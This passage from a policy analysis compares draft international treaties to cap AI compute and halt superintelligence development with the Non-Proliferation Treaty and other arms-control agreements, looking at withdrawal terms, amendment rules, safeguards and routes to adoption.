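The 2023 Prohibition Treaty contains no sanctions, trade embargo or permission to use force. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* requires each state to enforce the rules at home and report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. The clause refers to an "individual or group", so it is unclear whether it covers a government's own project. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter, and leave stronger enforcement to an agency they have yet to create. This approach avoids the legal problems of Article XII, but the treaty offers little beyond publicity against a permanent member of the Security Council. It also does not stop its parties from selling chips to countries outside it.

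The Conditional Treaty makes its parties responsible for enforcing a pause, but its recommendations include no provision for dealing with a state that ignores an institute's finding. This is surprising, because Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others in which treaties worked better if they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. They also describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international body to certify countries that met its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade as one of the two most promising incentives for joining, yet they leave it out of their list of provisions.

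ControlAI's plan includes severe penalties for companies. For states, the summary of *A Narrow Path* gives Phase 1 the goal of building institutions that can withstand “rogue development by state and non-state actors”, but it does not name the measures that would achieve this. It also calls for a response that is “coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed”, because of the dangers of acting alone. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows one government to attack on its own evidence, despite those dangers.

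## Withdrawal, duration and amendment

A government that wanted to build forbidden AI without breaking its promises could withdraw from the treaty first. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty and the MIRI draft both allow this, in wording borrowed from arms control treaties. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave if it decides that “extraordinary events” related to the treaty's subject have “jeopardized the supreme interests of its country”. The party makes this judgement alone, so the wording restrains it very little. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, has nearly the same formula. The treaties differ mainly in how much notice a departing state must give and what it has to give up.

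| Text | Notice | Who receives it | Must the state give reasons? | Duty to surrender anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council | Yes | None |
| START I | 6 months | The other party | Yes | None |
| 2023 Prohibition Treaty | 6 months | UN Secretary-General | Yes | None |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | CTB | No | Covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
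| *A Narrow Path* | No clause in its summary | – | – | – |
| Conditional Treaty | No clause | – | – | – |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three.)

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* closely follows the NPT on withdrawal. The departing state explains in its notice the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw, and the treaty stops binding it six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. The state could then start a training run of any size, using all the chips it had owned as a member.

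The MIRI draft does not require a withdrawing state to explain its decision. Giving reasons would be a small burden on that state and might help the others persuade it to stay. For example, if it was leaving because it suspected a secret project abroad, they could offer an inspection. Negotiators could restore the duty to give reasons by adding one sentence.

Neither the summary of *A Narrow Path* nor the recommendations of Scholefield and colleagues set terms for withdrawal. A finished treaty with the same gap would be harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN Secretary-General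 replied that it needed the consent of every other party.

### How long the notice should be

Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period for withdrawal, as in the Outer Space Treaty, to give officials time to remove or disable AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice.

Finke prefers four months because a member might have good reason to leave quickly. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest a leading AI data centre has been built so far is about four months. A member that gave twelve months' notice when building began would still be bound by the limit eight months after the outside country could start training.

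This scenario assumes that the members cannot stop the outsider. The MIRI draft assumes that they can, through embargoes and, if necessary, force, so a quick exit matters less. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

### What a departing state gives up

Article XV of the MIRI draft requires a departing state, during the notice period, to help the CTB and the Executive Council's members certify that the state “will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy” dangerous AI. The state must move all its covered chip clusters, and assets such as equipment for making advanced chips, to a location under Council-approved control, or permanently disable them.

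This condition is severe, because members may keep running large models that they trained before the agreement, but a departing state would lose the data centres that run them. The clause could also affect much more than AI, because the draft defines advanced chips so broadly. Taken literally, it would make South Korea dismantle much of its chip industry if it withdrew, including plants that make memory for phones. The drafters probably had AI chips in mind, and a narrower list of equipment would solve the problem.

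Scher and colleagues did not readily find an older withdrawal clause that goes as far as Article XV. Nuclear trade offers a partial precedent, since UN Security Council Resolution 1887 (2009) encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ended its IAEA safeguards. But that right covers only goods the supplier provided, whereas Article XV also covers chips and machines that the departing state built itself.

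### A major power that keeps its chips

Suppose that on 1 January 2030 the United States gave notice and announced that it would keep its data centres and chip factories.

The departing member would remain a full party for the next twelve months. It would have to respect the training limits, admit inspectors and surrender its chips, and refusing to do so would break the agreement. But it would also keep its seat on the Executive Council. Because Article XV does not suspend a departing member's vote, it could veto any finding against itself and reject every destination China proposed for the chips.

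Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend its obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. Disarmament treaties fit this condition well, since a state that keeps complying may be in danger once a rival stops. If the United States committed such a breach, China could therefore claim a right to resume large training runs. The other parties are unlikely to want this remedy, because the two countries would then be racing again. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

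The withdrawal would take effect on 1 January 2031. Article 70 of the convention frees a departing state from future obligations but preserves legal claims that arose while it was a party. The other parties could argue that the United States still had to surrender its chips to them, but the draft gives no court the power to order this. The ban on large training runs would no longer apply to the United States, and its biggest data centres could exceed the old limit within hours.

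The draft tries to close this gap by keeping former parties subject to Protective Actions. Article 70 lets a treaty set its own rules for what happens after a state leaves, so the coalition would have a better argument against a former party than against a country that never signed. The UN Charter would still limit the use of force, and attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. The United States could also veto Security Council sanctions. The remaining parties could refuse to sell the United States chips and chipmaking machines, but an embargo would take years to have its full effect.

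If the United States withdrew, China would be the only member of the Executive Council, unless the Council had expanded by then. China could run and even amend the agreement alone. America's allies would then have a strong reason to leave too. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal partly because they fear that one country's exit could lead to others.

The draft would be stronger if a withdrawal took effect only after the CTB had certified the surrender. Similarly, under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is at war when its twelve months' notice runs out must obey the treaty until the war ends. A government could still refuse to surrender its chips, but it could not then claim to have left lawfully.

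### North Korea's departure from the NPT

By Finke's count, North Korea is the only country to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the withdrawal 91 days later, one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002, as a later deal with the United States was collapsing, it expelled the IAEA's inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice a decade earlier.

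The NPT's members never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the treaty gives nobody the power to decide. Some states, including the United States, consider North Korea to be in violation. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017.

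A duty to surrender equipment would probably not have stopped North Korea. Having expelled inspectors and cut short its notice of withdrawal, it would have refused to hand over its plutonium as well. But that refusal would have been a clear breach more than three years before its nuclear test, leaving other governments less room to argue about whether to act. Article XV could provide the same kind of warning about AI, though a state that already had the chips might need only months, or less, to complete a dangerous training run.

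Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, in Resolution 1718, as a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty. The resolution is weak support for letting one state use force, because the Security Council made the decision and did not authorise force. Its authority came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had to obey whether or not it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues also concede that the sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

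The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better guide to how a superpower might leave. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal so that it could develop missile defences. Russia called this a mistake and abandoned the START II arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect. No country imposed sanctions on the United States. A superpower leaving an AI agreement might expect equally mild treatment, unless other governments feared superintelligence far more than missile defences.

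### Stronger ways to prevent an exit

The MIRI team mentions several devices that would make withdrawal harder but leaves them out, preferring what it calls “minimal deterrence methods”.

American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's chip clusters. Either country could then permanently disable the other's hardware if the other tried to withdraw from the treaty and keep the hardware. But a government could also use the switch in an unrelated crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan, and hackers might find a way to trigger it. Few leaders would give a rival that power over computers that their banks, hospitals or armed forces relied on.

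Every new AI chip could also have a built-in lock, so that it needs regular approval from several countries to keep working. If a country left, the others would stop approving its chips. This would be safer than an off-switch because nobody would have to destroy anything, and the chips could work again if the dispute ended. However, older chips would have no locks, and engineers would need years to make the locks secure against a capable state. A government might also refuse to accept the locks because a partner could withhold approval over something unrelated, such as a tariff. Requiring approval from any three of five countries, for example, would reduce this risk.

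The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if its owner withdrew. Iran did something similar under the 2015 nuclear deal when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. But a data centre is in constant use, so its owner would risk spying and severed cables as well as confiscation. The host might also keep the chips for its own AI project.

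All these measures would make the agreement harder to leave, and therefore harder to join. One reader of the draft doubted that any superpower would accept even the existing terms. A member of the MIRI team replied that a country outside the agreement would either lack AI chips or risk having the coalition disrupt its projects, which would make membership look better. He had little confidence in the draft's withdrawal terms and expected long negotiations over them. Expiring licences seem the most promising addition, since the parties could introduce them gradually and reverse a mistake.

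### Duration and review

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. The NPT initially had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could extend it, and START I had a term of 15 years. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty has no clause on duration, so it would presumably continue until its parties agreed to end it. The Conditional Treaty does not mention duration.

The MIRI agreement's unlimited duration does not guarantee that it would last. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had no end date, but it collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2019. If either superpower left the agreement, the halt could end just as quickly.

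Under the MIRI draft, all parties would meet every three years to review how the agreement is working. The NPT's review conferences are every five years, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and they think even three years may be too long. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty calls for a conference in Geneva at least once a year, where states would also discuss changes to its two compute thresholds. The treaty has no rule for how they would vote.

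Parties to the MIRI draft could criticise the agreement at its conferences but not change it there. The NPT's conferences do not amend that treaty either. The parties seek consensus at them, but failed to reach it in 2015 and 2022.

### Amendments without the other parties' consent

Only the Executive Council can amend the MIRI agreement. It sends a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the change takes effect as soon as every Council member agrees. Other states may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. These states have no vote on the Council's own proposals, no right to ratify them before they take effect, and no fixed period in which to object.

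The notes on Article XIV say that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the consent of the United States and China. MIRI's September 2025 version let any party, however small, block an amendment. Any party could propose one, and if a third of the parties supported considering it, all parties would have to accept it. An amendment that the Council recommended would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days.

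The NPT lies between these two versions. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, it applies only to states that ratify it. The nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment but cannot impose one on other states. The parties have never amended the treaty.

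Scher and colleagues argue that their rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it, since either Council member can refuse a change. It would also allow quick changes when both members agreed. But the other parties would be accepting in advance almost anything the United States and China later decided. The two governments could allow themselves larger training runs than everyone else, make other states pay for the CTB, or abolish the right to withdraw. A state that objected could leave while it still had that right, but it would have to give up its chips.

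International law allows states to agree to such a procedure, but they may face obstacles at home. An American president normally needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Senators might refuse to let a president's representative amend it later with only China's consent, and other legislatures would have even more reason to object, since their governments would have no say.

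There is a good case for making a lower training limit binding on every party, because a country that could opt out might become a haven for forbidden projects. This argument does not apply to changes in voting, budgets or withdrawal rights, for which the UN Charter offers a possible model. Amendments to the Charter bind all members once two thirds have voted to adopt them and two thirds, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them. Negotiators could keep the faster procedure for technical limits and require two thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, to approve other amendments.

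## How closely the texts follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The draft treaties are modelled mainly on the NPT, but they follow its wording more closely than its terms. The official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles, four of them a single sentence long. It is an unequal bargain in which most states give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, while five states keep their weapons.

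| NPT article | 2023 Prohibition Treaty | MIRI draft | Conditional Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, II and IX: two classes of state | One ban for all parties | One ban for all parties, but two governing states | Same audits for all parties |
| III: safeguards | Same purpose, but the agency does not exist yet | Inspections of all parties | Audits of models and developers |
| IV and V: peaceful use | Good-faith work on sharing benefits | Supervised ownership of chips | No clause |
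| VI: disarmament talks | Talks to end an AI arms race | No clause | No clause |
| VII: regional treaties | Freedom to set further national rules | No clause | No clause |
| VIII: review conferences | Every year | Every three years | No clause |
| X: withdrawal | Nearly the same clause, longer notice | Same grounds, but a duty to give up chips | No clause |

The borrowing from the NPT begins in the preambles. NPT parties undertake “to co-operate in facilitating” safeguards on peaceful nuclear activities, and parties to the MIRI draft undertake “to cooperate in facilitating” the verification of AI activities that stay well clear of superintelligence. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) has a preamble even closer to the NPT's. The NPT refers to the devastation that nuclear war would bring “upon all mankind”, and the 2023 treaty to catastrophic consequences “upon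 all humankind”. Both then acknowledge the need to “make every effort to avert the danger”.

### One ban for every state

Article I of the NPT binds the nuclear-weapon states, and Article II bans all other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

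None of the AI texts follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty in letting some states keep what others may not have. Under the 2023 Prohibition Treaty and the MIRI draft, no party could lawfully keep a superintelligence. Such a ban is easier to arrange than nuclear disarmament because nobody has a superintelligence yet. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required even the United States and Russia to destroy their stockpiles.

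Scher and colleagues present Article I of the NPT as the model for the first article of their MIRI draft, but a ban on a party's own development is closer to the NPT's Article II. The draft also closes a gap in the NPT by forbidding every party to assist or encourage banned research. Under the NPT, nuclear-weapon states may not “assist, encourage, or induce” other states to get nuclear weapons, but neither article expressly stops one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another to get them.

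The MIRI draft's governance is also unequal, since only the United States and China have seats on its Executive Council. The NPT gives its five nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments but does not let them run the inspections. The book draft of September 2025 is closer to the NPT in this respect, because its five permanent Council members are the five nuclear-weapon states.

The MIRI draft also has a cutoff date. Companies could keep the large models they had when the agreement took effect, but nobody could train new ones. This would favor existing AI companies roughly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967 favored existing nuclear states. The effect would be milder because anyone can download an open model and companies sell access to closed ones, while governments don't sell access to their nuclear weapons.

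Proposals for an exempt international laboratory, such as TAISC, have their nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One reader made a similar comparison about ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, describing it as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project with “a ban on competitors”. The Conditional Treaty explicitly rejects this kind of exemption.

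Article IX of the NPT required Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states to ratify the treaty before it entered into force. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty needs ratification by any two countries, so it could take effect without any country that has a large AI industry. The MIRI draft has no clause on signature, ratification or entry into force. Both drafts would be stronger if, like the NPT, they named the countries that must ratify.

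### Safeguards

Article III of the NPT requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. The MIRI draft extends inspections to every party, which makes sense because the two leading AI powers are the most likely to produce a superintelligence.

The IAEA's experience suggests that inspectors can monitor many sites at once. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency oversees more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Undeclared sites have been harder to monitor. Early safeguards concentrated on material that states had declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview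 operators, and 144 states had accepted such visits by June 2025. The nuclear system took 27 years to add these powers, whereas the MIRI draft provides for searches and interviews from the beginning.

MIRI's draft also sets a faster timetable. It allows 120 days for declaring chips, while the NPT gave its first members 180 days to start negotiating a safeguards agreement and another eighteen months to bring it into force.

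The two treaties also have opposite priorities when inspection and industry conflict. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards to avoid “hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties”, while the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors cannot check adequately.

The 2023 Prohibition Treaty copies the purpose of safeguards almost word for word from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: "verification of the fulfillment of its obligations assumed under this Treaty". But it gives this task to an agency that the parties have yet to negotiate. The Conditional Treaty relies mainly on audits of models and developers. The nuclear practices it borrows, such as the audit of safety culture, come from reactor regulation and have little to do with weapons control.

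Article III also governs exports. An NPT party may sell nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under safeguards, but the buyer does not have to be a member of the treaty. The MIRI draft is stricter, because its parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips to any non-member, even one willing to accept inspectors.

### What members get in return

Article IV of the NPT calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an “inalienable right” and obliges parties to facilitate “the fullest possible exchange” of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing countries. Japan and South Korea built large nuclear power industries as members.

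The MIRI draft offers supervised access to chips instead. The coalition could narrow this permission later. The draft also doesn't require anyone to supply chips, so a poor country would be free to buy hardware it might not be able to afford.

MIRI describes more generous terms in a separate post on countries that stay outside the agreement. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs. Small countries might otherwise hesitate to join, because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity. MIRI expects the large founding members to do much of the monitoring early on, when it costs most.

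MIRI wants participation at least as wide as the NPT's, but its draft's articles omit most of these offers. The closest they come is a provision that makes Council members pay the regular budget. A government deciding whether to sign would want the treaty to state its right to use the clusters, as Article IV of the NPT states the right to use nuclear technology.

Under the NPT, engineers may design better reactors and other members are supposed to help, whereas the MIRI draft classes the design of more efficient AI chips as restricted research. Members would get access to a technology whose most general forms had deliberately been kept from improving. That access could still be very valuable, since existing models have many uses, but it would probably appeal less to a country that hoped to build its own AI industry.

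MIRI also proposes penalties for countries that stay out of the treaty. Members could ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies with no safety costs could not undercut companies in member countries. They could also restrict raw materials for the chip industry and arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work. The NPT contains no such penalties. The import ban seems the most useful, because it would remove part of the profit from staying outside and would not require force.

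Article VII of the 2023 Prohibition Treaty commits states to work towards distributing the "potential benefits" of safe AI globally. The phrase appears in Article V of the NPT, which concerns peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours. A device for digging a canal would also work as a bomb, so Article V offered non-nuclear states the benefits of an explosion at low cost without letting them own the device. Renting time on a monitored chip would similarly let a state use the chip without owning it. But no state ever received a nuclear explosion under Article V, which shows the risk of promising benefits before anyone knows what they will be. The 2023 treaty does not specify what the benefits are, who would provide them or who would pay.

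The Conditional Treaty offers no specific benefit for joining, although Scholefield and colleagues report that sharing AI resources could attract states that do not lead AI development, and perhaps also leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The treaty's main attraction is how little it restricts. Otto Barten explains in his post on the treaty that it would not affect narrow systems for tasks such as climate modelling or finding new medicines.

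ControlAI's plan has a similar weakness. *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* points out that the plan's first phase, Phase 0, gives states no incentive to join the treaty system. One reader of the plan suggested that GUARD, its joint research body, could win over the industry by selling shares and subscriptions. This might bring companies in, but investors would then expect GUARD to release more capable products, and the plan is meant to remove that pressure.

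### The promise to negotiate

Article VI of the NPT requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on “effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race” and on disarmament. Article IX of the 2023 Prohibition Treaty requires similar talks on “the cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race”. It also covers the prevention of any future race, and it omits the NPT's phrase “at an early date”.

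The clause has a different function in each treaty. In the NPT, it was one of the concessions the nuclear powers made in exchange for keeping their weapons. The 2023 treaty gives no party such a privilege and already bans the most dangerous systems, so its clause would matter mainly for AI trained with less computation than the cap, such as some military systems. The 2023 clause lists no measures and sets no deadline. The NPT's history suggests that such a promise is weak by itself, since all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals more than half a century later.

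Neither the MIRI draft nor the recommendations for the Conditional Treaty have an equivalent of Article VI. MIRI's omission is understandable because there are no superintelligences to dismantle, but the draft gives the United States and China lasting control of the Council without requiring any commitment about that control. A duty to negotiate a larger Council by a fixed date would be a natural equivalent, and it would give other states a better reason to accept unequal terms at the start.

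### Parts taken from other treaties

The NPT contains little detail on how inspectors should work, so the MIRI draft takes many of its mechanisms from other sources. Its challenge inspections and dispute procedure come from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Several ideas about data come from START I. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, much as parties to the MIRI draft would register their chip clusters. START I also banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with civilian rockets. MIRI similarly wants AI chips kept apart from other computers. The two countries also shared telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, and any equipment needed to play it back. Scher and colleagues see this as a precedent for inspecting training runs. The rule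 against interfering with another country's satellites comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

For numerical caps, the texts cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty, both of which had problems. The test ban was signed in 1974 but took effect only in 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. In the meantime, the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations based on seismic estimates that many scientists thought were too high. A FLOP limit could cause similar disputes if inspectors had to estimate the computation used in a secret training run from its electricity use.

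The naval treaty allowed Britain and the United States five tons of capital ships each for every three it allowed Japan. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The MIRI draft avoids this grievance by setting the same training limit for everyone.

START I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty were agreements between two rivals with comparable forces, each able to check the other and retaliate. They are good precedents for the United States and China, but less helpful for a country such as Brazil or Kenya, which would have to accept inspections without being able to carry out comparable checks on the superpowers.

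In *The Architecture of the Threshold*, Baxter suggests modelling an AI treaty on the Montreal Protocol. A verifiable ceiling on training would apply to everyone, so nobody could race ahead while others followed safety rules. The protocol also encouraged countries to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and setting up a fund to help developing countries comply. Every UN member eventually joined, which is a better record than the NPT's. But the chemical industry could develop substitutes for the banned products, whereas an AI company has no obvious substitute for a large training run.

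### Are chips like fissile material?

The nuclear analogy depends mostly on scarcity. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, so inspectors can focus more on the material than on who knows how a bomb works. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as “detectable, excludable, and quantifiable”, meaning that governments can find it, deny access to it and count it.

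Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. MIRI points out that they break down or become obsolete, so a country under an embargo would gradually lose its usable stock. Plutonium lasts far longer, since the main isotope used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

Supporters can also argue that controls on materials have survived leaks of knowledge. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a weapon design, but it never made the material for a bomb and abandoned its programme in 2003.

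A better algorithm reduces the number of chips a country needs, whereas a leaked bomb design does not greatly reduce the amount of plutonium it needs. MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given level of AI falls by two thirds every year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb would drop to about 100 grams after four years (8,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 99). No inspectorate could rely on material controls for long under those conditions. In its 2026 summary, MIRI itself calls software “considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes”.

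Unlike a bomb, an AI model can also be copied, so someone who steals its weights can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. Chip controls limit the number of copies but cannot undo the theft.

Civilian use is also harder to distinguish from prohibited use with AI chips than with uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need around 90%, so inspectors can tell ordinary fuel from bomb material by measuring enrichment. The same AI chip, however, can both answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model. Slow network connections, which hinder large training runs, might serve as a partial equivalent of low enrichment. But unlike enrichment limits, which rely on the fixed properties of uranium, they would work only with current algorithms.

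Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI development. States have often made companies obey treaties, so this difference is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues add that the US government could take over private chips under its constitutional power to take property for public use, if it compensated the owners. The difficulty would be political and financial, because the chips' owners would have much more to lose than the makers of a few banned chemicals.

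The NPT also addressed a known danger. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and a test explosion clearly showed that a country had the bomb. Superintelligence has no such agreed marker, so a government can accept the NPT's reasoning and still doubt that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit.

If MIRI is right about the danger, states would have less reason to cheat than they do with nuclear weapons. A country that builds a bomb gains a deterrent, but building a superintelligence with present methods would probably destroy everyone, including the country that built it. A government that disagreed with MIRI would expect enormous military and economic gains, and might be more tempted to cheat than any country seeking nuclear weapons.

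The analogy with the NPT is most useful as an argument for tracking chips. It gives much less support to the idea that tracking them could keep AI development within a limit for decades. Chips' private ownership and civilian value make a treaty hard to negotiate, but falling computing requirements could make a treaty fail even if every member obeyed it, a problem that has never arisen under the NPT.

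### Ranking the texts

This ranking is based on wording and legal structure. A ranking based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's underlying bargain would put MIRI's two drafts ahead of the 2023 treaty, because the drafts combine privileged states, export controls and supervised civilian use.

1. **The 2023 Prohibition Treaty** is the closest. It adapts language from the NPT's preamble and from Articles III, V, VI, VII, VIII and X, and leaves most of the inspection system to later negotiations. Its largest departure is to put all states under the same ban.
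2. **MIRI's book draft** has an NPT-style preamble and opening article, an agency comparable to the IAEA, and permanent Council seats for the five nuclear-weapon states. It has no promise like Article VI.
3. **The MIRI draft of November 2025** keeps most of that wording but replaces the agency with a coalition under two powers. Its system of mutual checks owes more to the treaties between Washington and Moscow.
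4. ***A Narrow Path* and TAISC** share the NPT's aim of stopping the spread of a dangerous technology, and ControlAI's plan includes monitoring like the IAEA's. Their joint research bodies have no counterpart in the NPT, and neither document is a full treaty text with clauses to compare.
5. **The Conditional Treaty** is the furthest away. It bans no technology in advance, has no clauses on peaceful use, disarmament or withdrawal, and takes its risk limit from reactor safety.

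## How such a treaty could come about, and how far governments have moved

None of these texts can work until governments want them. Scher and colleagues admit that “there does not yet exist the political will” for their agreement and offer it as a long-term goal. The drafters disagree about what should happen first. MIRI's team describes a gradual path that begins with the United States and China, while ControlAI would begin with national laws. The Existential Risk Observatory would ask states to promise a pause before they agree on how dangerous AI is.

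### From a joint declaration to a full agreement

Appendix C of the MIRI draft divides the gradual path into six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware runs them and where their data centres are. They keep model weights and algorithms secret but give notice of large training runs.
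3. The two governments negotiate the training ban, chip monitoring and research limits, and test ways of checking chip use.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. During the halt, researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely, using what the halt has taught them.

The drafters call this “a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation” and give no dates. The declaration would extend a 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

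The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. Governments that notify each other of large training runs have to agree on how to count FLOP, and inspectors can find faults in their methods before anyone's security depends on them.

But nobody has to stop training until Stage Four. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to go from setting up their hotline in 1963 to first limiting their long-range missiles in 1972. Even if the first three AI stages took only three years, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Negotiators would have to lower the cap before the agreement began, and they would have more chips to find.

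Appendix B lists steps that need no treaty. Governments could map the world's AI chips, open a hotline between American and Chinese officials, and pay for trial inspections using satellite data. The United States could work with China on standards for testing whether openly released models help people make biological weapons. Governments could also avoid building secret data centres. Most of these steps would make sense even to a government that never intended to accept a halt, so they are the easiest part of MIRI's plan to defend.

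### Starting with national laws

ControlAI began drafting national bills after *A Narrow Path*. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as “a first step toward an international agreement”. One country's ban would not prevent superintelligence, but it would give that country a legal definition, trained inspectors and a reason to persuade others to accept the same limits.

Some treaties began with national bans. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before most of the world's governments agreed on a treaty against them. The mine treaty still saves lives in the countries that joined, although the United States, Russia and China never did. A ban on superintelligence would achieve much less without the United States and China, since their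 companies are the most likely to build it.

The Apart Research sprint on *A Narrow Path* in June 2025 found weaknesses in this route. One entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, criticised the plan for its lack of incentives to join, its inequitable licensing system and its failure to prepare for rare, unexpected shocks. The entry's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, proposed supervising chips from the factory onwards but conceded that even an improved plan could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

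The lack of incentives is a serious problem for a plan that starts with national laws. The first country to legislate may lose AI companies to its neighbours before any other country has promised anything in return.

The sprint's case study of China questions whether regulators there could be independent and describes several other ways the plan could fail. Chinese officials often win promotion through economic growth, so a local government might protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A company might also train parts of a model separately, each below the licensing threshold, and combine them after an audit.

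China's incentive to comply could also weaken, because an embargo will hurt it less once it can make enough advanced chips at home instead of importing them. *A Narrow Path* leaves the problem of states that break their promises to Phase 1, after the national laws are in place. The case study recommends offering market access, chips and prominent roles in joint research from the start. It also suggests presenting some foreign supervision as technical assistance, since the IAEA can observe local operators while training and equipping them.

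These scenarios come from a brief hackathon, and nobody has tested them on an AI company. Some could happen elsewhere, because American states also compete for data centres. The case study warns against concluding that China cannot take part, and suggests that the United States and the leading AI companies may be a bigger obstacle.

### A bill in Britain

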